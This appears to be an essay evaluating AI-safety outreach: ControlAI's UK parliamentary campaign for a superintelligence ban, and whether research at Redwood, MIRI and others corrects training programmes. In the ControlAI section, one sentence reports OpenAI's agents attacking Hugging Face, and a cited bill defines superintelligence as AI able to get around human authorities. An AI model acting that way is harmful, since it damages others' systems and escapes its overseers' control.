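ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligent AI, has been briefing British politicians since late 2024. Signatories of its *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security" and that the UK should introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed (lgonza, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*). On 30 July, Fortune (2026) reported more than 125.

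Only 93 of the 125 signatories sat in the Westminster Parliament, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 held one of the 650 seats in the Commons. The other 32 belonged to the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, whose members can't vote on bills at Westminster.

The campaign's theory is that each public signature makes it easier for other politicians to speak. A politician who is privately worried may say nothing for fear of looking foolish, but a list of colleagues who have signed shows that the worry is respectable. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* calls this building "common knowledge". Once politicians understood the problem, ControlAI began arguing for a ban on superintelligence, which goes further than the statement they had signed. So the number of signatures overstates support for a ban if some signatories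 want only regulation.

The evidence that ControlAI caused most of the signatures is fairly good. According to lgonza, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI when ControlAI started. About 48.5% of politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting the campaign went on to sign. By contrast, over 10,000 emails from members of the public produced an estimated five to ten signatures. All 125 had signed before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack didn't prompt them. But politicians who agree to a meeting may already be more sympathetic than their colleagues, so ControlAI can't expect to persuade half of Parliament.

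lgonza calls the campaign among the fastest and most resource-efficient in recent British political history, after comparing it with eight others. The assessment discloses that its authors belong to a group that works with ControlAI, that some ControlAI staff helped to found the group, and that ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft. Dividing the assessment's own figures by time and by the number of staff who worked with politicians gives a more mixed picture.

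| Campaign | Supporters | Per year | Per year for each parliamentary staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 politicians | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 politicians | 45 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI recruited quickly, but perhaps no more efficiently than Zero Hour, which relied heavily on volunteers. The People's Pledge won nearly twice as many MPs in less time, though it had a sympathetic press and an issue everyone already knew about. ControlAI's rate also depends on when it started. lgonza counts from December 2024, but *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers* dates the first briefings to September of that year, which would reduce the rate from 94 a year to 75.

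The comparison also mixes very different commitments. MPs supported the Big Ask by signing a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little. The government still announced a climate change bill 18 months after that campaign began, and the bill became law two years later. How hard signatures are to get is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a campaign will lead to a law.

### Did the campaign change what the government does?

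ControlAI has good evidence for several steps after the signatures. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) credits it with leading to two debates in the House of Lords. ControlAI also advised on an amendment, proposed by MPs in March 2026, that would let the government order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It wrote the bill to ban superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Writing the bill is enough to show that ControlAI contributed to it, without using Bayes' rule.

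Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) names five of them besides Sobel, four of whom were already on ControlAI's list by May. As the theory predicts, these four signed a mild statement and went on to support a stronger demand. A proper test would compare the full lists and count how many of the original signatories declined.

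The government's response is much less encouraging. Its AI update of 7 September listed no bill on frontier AI, and the government told reporters that Sobel's bill wasn't the right approach. It also rejected an emergency "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

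On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announces a new cabinet committee on AI and a plan to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20. It lists four principles, including human control and independent checks on developers, but does not mention a ban on superintelligence or a British law on frontier AI.

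ControlAI's supporters had asked for action at the G20 in September, and by the end of November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had promised some. But several other things could explain his promise. A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The government's AI Security Institute had sent him a letter about the growing risks. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. Tom Ough, a journalist quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks it took the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

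The promise is therefore weak evidence that the campaign worked. Suppose the promise had an 80% chance of happening if ControlAI had influenced Burnham and a 60% chance if it hadn't, because any prime minister about to chair the G20 might have reacted to these events in the same way. If the probability that ControlAI contributed was 30% before the promise, it rises only to 36% afterward. ControlAI's earlier access to Downing Street may not have helped much either, because it had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May and Burnham took over only in July.

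Officials' drafts of the Compact could provide better evidence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* reports that ControlAI's bill defines superintelligence by its ability to neutralise or get around human authorities, and would have the government monitor "precursors" that could help someone build it. If the drafts used that definition or asked for that kind of monitoring, the overlap would be hard to explain without ControlAI's influence. If a draft from before 11 September proposed putting AI on the G20 agenda, the letter can't have given officials the idea, though an earlier briefing might have.

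An evaluator could also interview senior officials and political journalists without telling them that the subject was AI. ControlAI's theory would look stronger if they named superintelligence unprompted and traced their interest to colleagues in Parliament, and weaker if they all talked about the cyberattack. Because ControlAI contacts politicians in batches, it could also randomly choose whom to invite first, then count how often each group mentions superintelligence in Parliament over the next six months. This comparison would cost little because Parliament publishes the speeches.

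lgonza argues that ControlAI's results are more impressive because of the opposition. Over 16 months, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the technology, and about one with ControlAI. This makes the signatures more impressive, but it also identifies a weakness in the theory. ControlAI has mostly reached politicians who can ask for a law, while the industry has talked to the ministers who decide whether the government will support one.

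Teles and Schmitt would probably say that it is too early to judge. A cause can make little progress for years and then advance suddenly, and if that happens, a draft bill and a list of supporters could be valuable. This defence is reasonable, but it would also apply to a campaign that was never going to work. ControlAI could make its campaign easier to evaluate by stating now what it expects by a certain date, such as how many ministers will support binding regulation by the end of 2027.

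Passing a law wouldn't show whether the campaign had made anyone safer, either. A British ban might influence other countries, have little effect because the leading companies are mostly American, or lead politicians to think they had solved the problem. The methods in this section can trace a campaign's influence on the law, but working out the law's effects requires other evidence.

### From one law to a thousand careers

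These methods should work best on movement-building results that, like the passage of a law, are rare, public and documented. One example is the founding of Apollo Research, which Marius Hobbhahn says wouldn't exist without MATS. An evaluator could look for emails or funding applications from before he joined the programme that show whether he was already planning an organisation, then ask his co-founders and funders when they first heard of it. Dated records would be more convincing than his memory, and a detailed plan from before MATS would weaken the claim.

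A government decision has a date, a small number of people who made it, and often a file. Most career decisions don't leave this kind of evidence. Someone who moves into AI safety may have decided gradually, over two years of conversations, and is usually the only person who can say how it happened. A programme can get better evidence by asking applicants what they will do if it rejects them, and keeping the answers. It could then compare a graduate's later account with the plans they gave when they applied.

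Another difference is the time required. If tracing one career took two working days, tracing 1,000 would take one person about nine years. A random sample of 50 would take 100 days. If the programme had clearly contributed to 30% of those careers, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. But if one graduate in fifty matters far more than the rest, a sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of including none of them. An evaluator could trace every known exceptional career and a random sample of the rest, and keep the two sets of results separate.

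Outcome harvesting can find outcomes that a programme's usual feedback form misses, such as two participants starting a reading group that later became a research team. The organisers would still have to ask about harm and search for people who left. Bellwether interviews might suit a funder that wants to know which programmes employers value. The interviewer could ask research leads where their best recent hires came from, without revealing who was paying for the interviews or which programmes they covered.

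The organisers of a course with a thousand graduates can also compare them with similar people who didn't attend. For ordinary careers, they will usually learn more from this comparison than from a detailed history of each career. Campaigns lack this advantage. Britain will make only one decision about Sobel's bill, so nobody can compare it with a hundred similar decisions that ControlAI didn't try to influence.

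## Does doing research alongside outreach correct the outreach?

Some movement builders also do object-level work, which gives them another possible answer to the feedback-loop argument. If people who run a course also do research, they may find out that the course teaches a method that doesn't work. They may also work beside former students and see which of them do well. Researchers who respect them may tell them frankly when their advertisements misrepresent the field.

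All of this is plausible, but it counts as feedback only if it changes a decision about the outreach, such as what to teach, whom to invite or whether to continue.

### Donors who came looking for GiveWell

GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the few it thinks do the most good per dollar, is the early model for this approach. It put little effort into marketing in its first years but still attracted many donors, including a large foundation. GiveWell believed that much of its most valuable publicity came from enthusiastic people who had sought it out. It thought it had grown mainly by improving its research and helping its existing audience understand that research.

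This explanation comes from GiveWell itself and is hard to check. A donor who heard about GiveWell from a friend would also appear to have sought it out, and nobody knows how fast GiveWell would have grown with more marketing. People also have less reason to remember organisations that did equally good research and attracted nobody.

GiveWell's research can correct its outreach because the research is what it offers donors. If its staff find that a charity is weaker than they thought, they can change the list of recommendations, and donors who follow the list will give elsewhere. In an AI safety course, research and outreach aren't connected this directly. The organisers tell students that the field needs them and that the course will help, and a paper about the inner workings of a language model doesn't test either claim.

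### Redwood Research and its bootcamps

In October 2021, Redwood had ten staff and described itself as a research lab for applied alignment. It also trained newcomers through MLAB, a bootcamp it ran twice that mainly taught general machine-learning skills, and REMIX, which brought in 30 to 50 junior people to work on interpretability in the winter of 2022–23. It also managed Constellation, an office it shared with other AI safety organisations. By early 2023 Redwood had received just over $21 million, about two thirds of it for its own operations and a third for Constellation.

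In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe how Redwood's own results undermined its interpretability work at about the time of REMIX. By late 2022 the team could measure how good an explanation of a network was by replacing the activity that the explanation treated as irrelevant and checking how much of the behaviour remained. Explanations that researchers had given over the years got unimpressive scores. Shlegeris says they had really thought some of these explanations were good.

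Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, reached a similar conclusion by studying how very small language models choose between "is" and "was". He tried to split each prediction into the effects of individual words, then pairs, then larger combinations. He found many small rules, such as paying more attention to a capitalised word, but no simple summary that reproduced the model's behaviour. He came to think researchers often find one real mechanism and mistake it for the whole explanation.

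Redwood then moved away from interpretability. Shlegeris now thinks it shouldn't have worked on interpretability at all, and should have thought harder about how AI development would go and what the overall plan for safety should be. He couldn't have learned that from surveying bootcamp graduates. A training organisation without researchers might have gone on teaching the method for years, encouraged by good ratings.

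So research did change a belief that some of Redwood's outreach depended on, and Redwood ran REMIX only once. But the change came too late for the people who spent that winter learning the method. Critics pointed out in 2023 that Redwood had expanded quickly into work it expected to give up within about six months, and they thought many of the participants' projects had failed for lack of mentoring. Redwood's staff could hardly have known much sooner, since the disappointing scores were new, but they could have started with five participants instead of 30 or more.

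Greenblatt never published most of his work, so other organisers had little chance to learn from it. Someone teaching interpretability elsewhere in 2023 would have had to know him to hear about it. A research team can correct its own organisation's outreach this way, but it can help correct other people's outreach only if it publishes its disappointing results.

MLAB was less vulnerable to this kind of mistake because someone who has learned to train and debug a model can use that skill on almost any technical project. An organiser who suspects that current methods won't last therefore has a reason to teach more general skills.

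Redwood gained more clearly from working with its recruits. Greenblatt had agreed to write teaching material for MLAB and help teach it. After he arrived, Redwood moved him to research, and he later led some of its best-known projects. Asya Bergal describes another teaching assistant, Max, who expected to stay for three days but stayed for six weeks. That led to an internship at Redwood, where he got to know the person who later offered him a job. Someone at ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, reported that Redwood's programmes had been its biggest single source of hires, accounting for three employees and two more people on trial. The writer was close to people at Redwood, but ARC Evals would know whom it had hired.

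These were all decisions about whom to hire. Using the same experience to improve a bootcamp's admissions is harder, because staff who train 40 people and hire three will learn most about the three who already seemed best.

### Three other combinations

FAR.AI also does research, holds events and runs an office for AI safety researchers. Its events are among the biggest grantees of Bergal's team. Researchers may be more willing to accept an invitation from colleagues than from a recruiter, so FAR.AI's papers could help it attract the right people to its events. But that would show only that the research helps with recruitment. Better evidence that it corrects the outreach would be a session that FAR.AI dropped because its own experiments had contradicted the speaker.

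The Center for AI Safety combines research with courses and political advocacy. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Its standing as a research organisation probably helped it persuade academics, but signatures are as indirect a measure here as in ControlAI's campaign. Research has a better chance of correcting the courses. In 2024 the Center's researchers reported that scores on many safety benchmarks rise along with a model's general abilities, so a better score needn't mean a safer model. A teacher who had told students to trust those benchmarks would have good reason to change the lesson.

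Disappointing research led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to change its main activity. After years of mathematical research into alignment, it reported in December 2020 that it had made limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017. In January 2024 it announced that it would now prioritise policy and public communication, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and had seen the public and governments become more willing to discuss the danger.

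This is a clearer case than Redwood's of research changing a decision about outreach, because MIRI itself gave the lack of progress as a reason. It now wants governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people, which makes sense if research can't solve the problem in time. But slow progress on MIRI's own approach is only moderate evidence about other approaches, and no evidence that a public campaign will work. If MIRI judges its planned march on Washington by whether 100,000 people sign up, it will rely on the same kind of proxy as other campaigners.

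### When the message comes first

Combining research with outreach can also make errors harder to correct. An organisation that has told the public that AI is dangerous has a reason to choose experiments that are likely to confirm it, even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose its researchers test a harmless model in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. If the organisation publicises only the alarming results, its research will seem to support its message while adding almost no evidence. Its researchers can avoid this by announcing all ten tests in advance and publishing every result.

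A disappointing result is also more awkward for such an organisation than for a lab that only does research. Besides losing a project, an organisation that has built a course around the method may have to tell hundreds of graduates that it taught them the wrong thing.

Good papers can also lead funders to trust outreach that nobody has tested. A funder who admires an organisation's experiments may assume that its bootcamp is equally careful, although designing an experiment and choosing students are different skills. Sometimes funders trust an organisation even before it publishes papers. Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10 million in 2021, when Redwood had little to show beyond its founders' reputations. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff also worked in Constellation, a space for which Open Philanthropy paid Redwood. They could therefore see a lot of Redwood's work at first hand, but being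 so close also made it harder for them to judge Redwood independently.

### A fifth of an organiser's time

In a post on 29 June 2022, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed that people who do only outreach could try to get the same benefit by spending part of their time on object-level matters. He first titled the post *There is no separate "community building" track*, but soon changed the title after a commenter objected that such a track plainly existed. *Link post for 2022 July EA Updates* (2022) lists the post under its original title.

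Cotton-Barratt thought that people who decide how to build a community need to know in detail what the object-level work requires. He wrote that this knowledge could in some cases turn harmful outreach into useful outreach. He suggested that they spend at least 20% of their time doing object-level work themselves or asking the people who do it what is holding them back. This could mean ten weeks a year or one year in five. He admitted that the figure was arbitrary, and would have accepted 12% or 30% but was sceptical of 2% or 80%. He thought more than half was reasonable for student organisers, as Emma Williamson had suggested the day before. Caterers and others who don't decide what the outreach should be could ignore the rule.

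Claire Zabel, the grantmaker who had designed Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey with Rose, replied that keeping up with new directions in AI safety research had almost never affected her decisions. When she asked safety researchers whom they wanted to hire, they described very smart, hardworking people who understood the goals and were extremely gifted in a subject like mathematics or computer science. That answer hadn't changed in years and hardly depended on the research agenda. She had also formed detailed views on biosecurity strategy during a few years of working on it, but these hadn't helped much with decisions about community building, compared with finding experts she trusted and interviewing them every six months. She put her own share at 5–10% of her time.

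Zabel's reply carries some weight because she had studied one field deeply and another less deeply, and had noticed little difference in her decisions. But a grantmaker makes broader choices than someone who writes a syllabus, and Zabel could have missed decisions that more knowledge would have changed. Her description of the ideal recruit may also be out of date, because employers have since told MATS that people who can create research agendas are becoming more valuable.

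A manager at 80,000 Hours objected to the cost. In a larger team, the manager wrote, it is a challenge to keep even 30–60% of your time free for your top priority. Spending another 20% on a side project would therefore use up a third to two thirds of that time. Let $f$ be the share of time available for the top priority, and suppose that better knowledge makes each remaining hour more valuable by a proportion $g$. The 20% is worth spending only if

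$$(f-0.2)(1+g) \ge f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g \ge \frac{0.2}{f-0.2}$$

Each remaining hour has to become 50% more valuable if $f$ is 60%, and three times as valuable if $f$ is 30%. Cotton-Barratt guessed that 80,000 Hours would have something like 30% more impact if it could double its knowledge of object-level priorities without spending any time on it. That wouldn't be enough in either case. But spending only 5% of people's time requires a gain of just 9–20%, so a 30% gain would easily justify it if they could learn that much in so little time.

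The calculation doesn't apply if the outreach is doing harm, because doing it more efficiently would then make things worse. This was Cotton-Barratt's more serious worry, and nobody in the debate estimated how often outreach is harmful.

The two sides were closer in practice than their percentages suggest. The manager said many staff at 80,000 Hours already learned about object-level problems on the job, for instance while preparing a podcast interview, and that a good number probably reached 20% that way. The manager also found it very useful to spend 3–5% of their own time talking to people who do object-level work, and regretted doing too little of this after the pandemic began.

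Most people in the debate described how useful the knowledge felt but rarely named a decision it had changed. Someone who worked on the Effective Altruism Forum read technical papers during flights, and said this mostly made them better at making TikToks about obscure theorems. But someone from LessWrong thought that following alignment research had been really important for the site's strategy.

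Researchers could instead do more of the outreach. One of the people Bergal consulted thinks that people doing object-level work should spend more of their time helping with capacity building, and Shlegeris encourages Redwood's staff to take part in it. An experienced researcher who gives a talk doesn't need a day a week to catch up on the field, though the talk takes time away from research.

### Borrowing researchers' judgement

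MATS specialises in training, but the researchers who mentor its fellows also choose them and watch them work. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes plans for a change in research focus, more support for mentors in AI governance, and an advisory board to help select mentors. Researchers on such a board could influence what fellows work on before the programme starts, so MATS could benefit from their judgement without having a research department.

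The mentors also thought that, within a year, 77% of the fellows they evaluated could publish at a top conference, 41% could persuade a safety team to hire them, and 16% could start a new organisation in the field. These opinions are hard to check, because a fellow who could start an organisation might not do so. If mentors instead gave probabilities of what fellows would do, MATS could compare them with the results a year later and find out whose judgement to trust.

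Shlegeris told Bergal that MATS and Redwood had different philosophies of how to increase technical safety research. He thinks it is very unclear which worked better, but that MATS looks "at the very least competitive". He runs Redwood and has more reason than most people to prefer its approach, so his opinion counts against the idea that good outreach needs a research team in the same organisation.

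The funder's 2023 survey can't settle the matter. Of the 329 respondents, nine named Redwood among their four main influences, including seven who named its bootcamps, MLAB or REMIX, and six named MATS. With numbers this small, the bootcamps could have been between a third and four times as influential as MATS.

Many careers involve both kinds of organisation anyway. Adam, another of Bergal's examples, met Shlegeris at a retreat held by Harvard's student group for AI safety. Adam then did MATS at Redwood, where researchers saw his work before employing him, and he has worked there ever since. Redwood's experience with recruits would also correct the outreach only if its researchers told MATS and the student group about the people who disappointed them, and the organisers then changed whom they look for.
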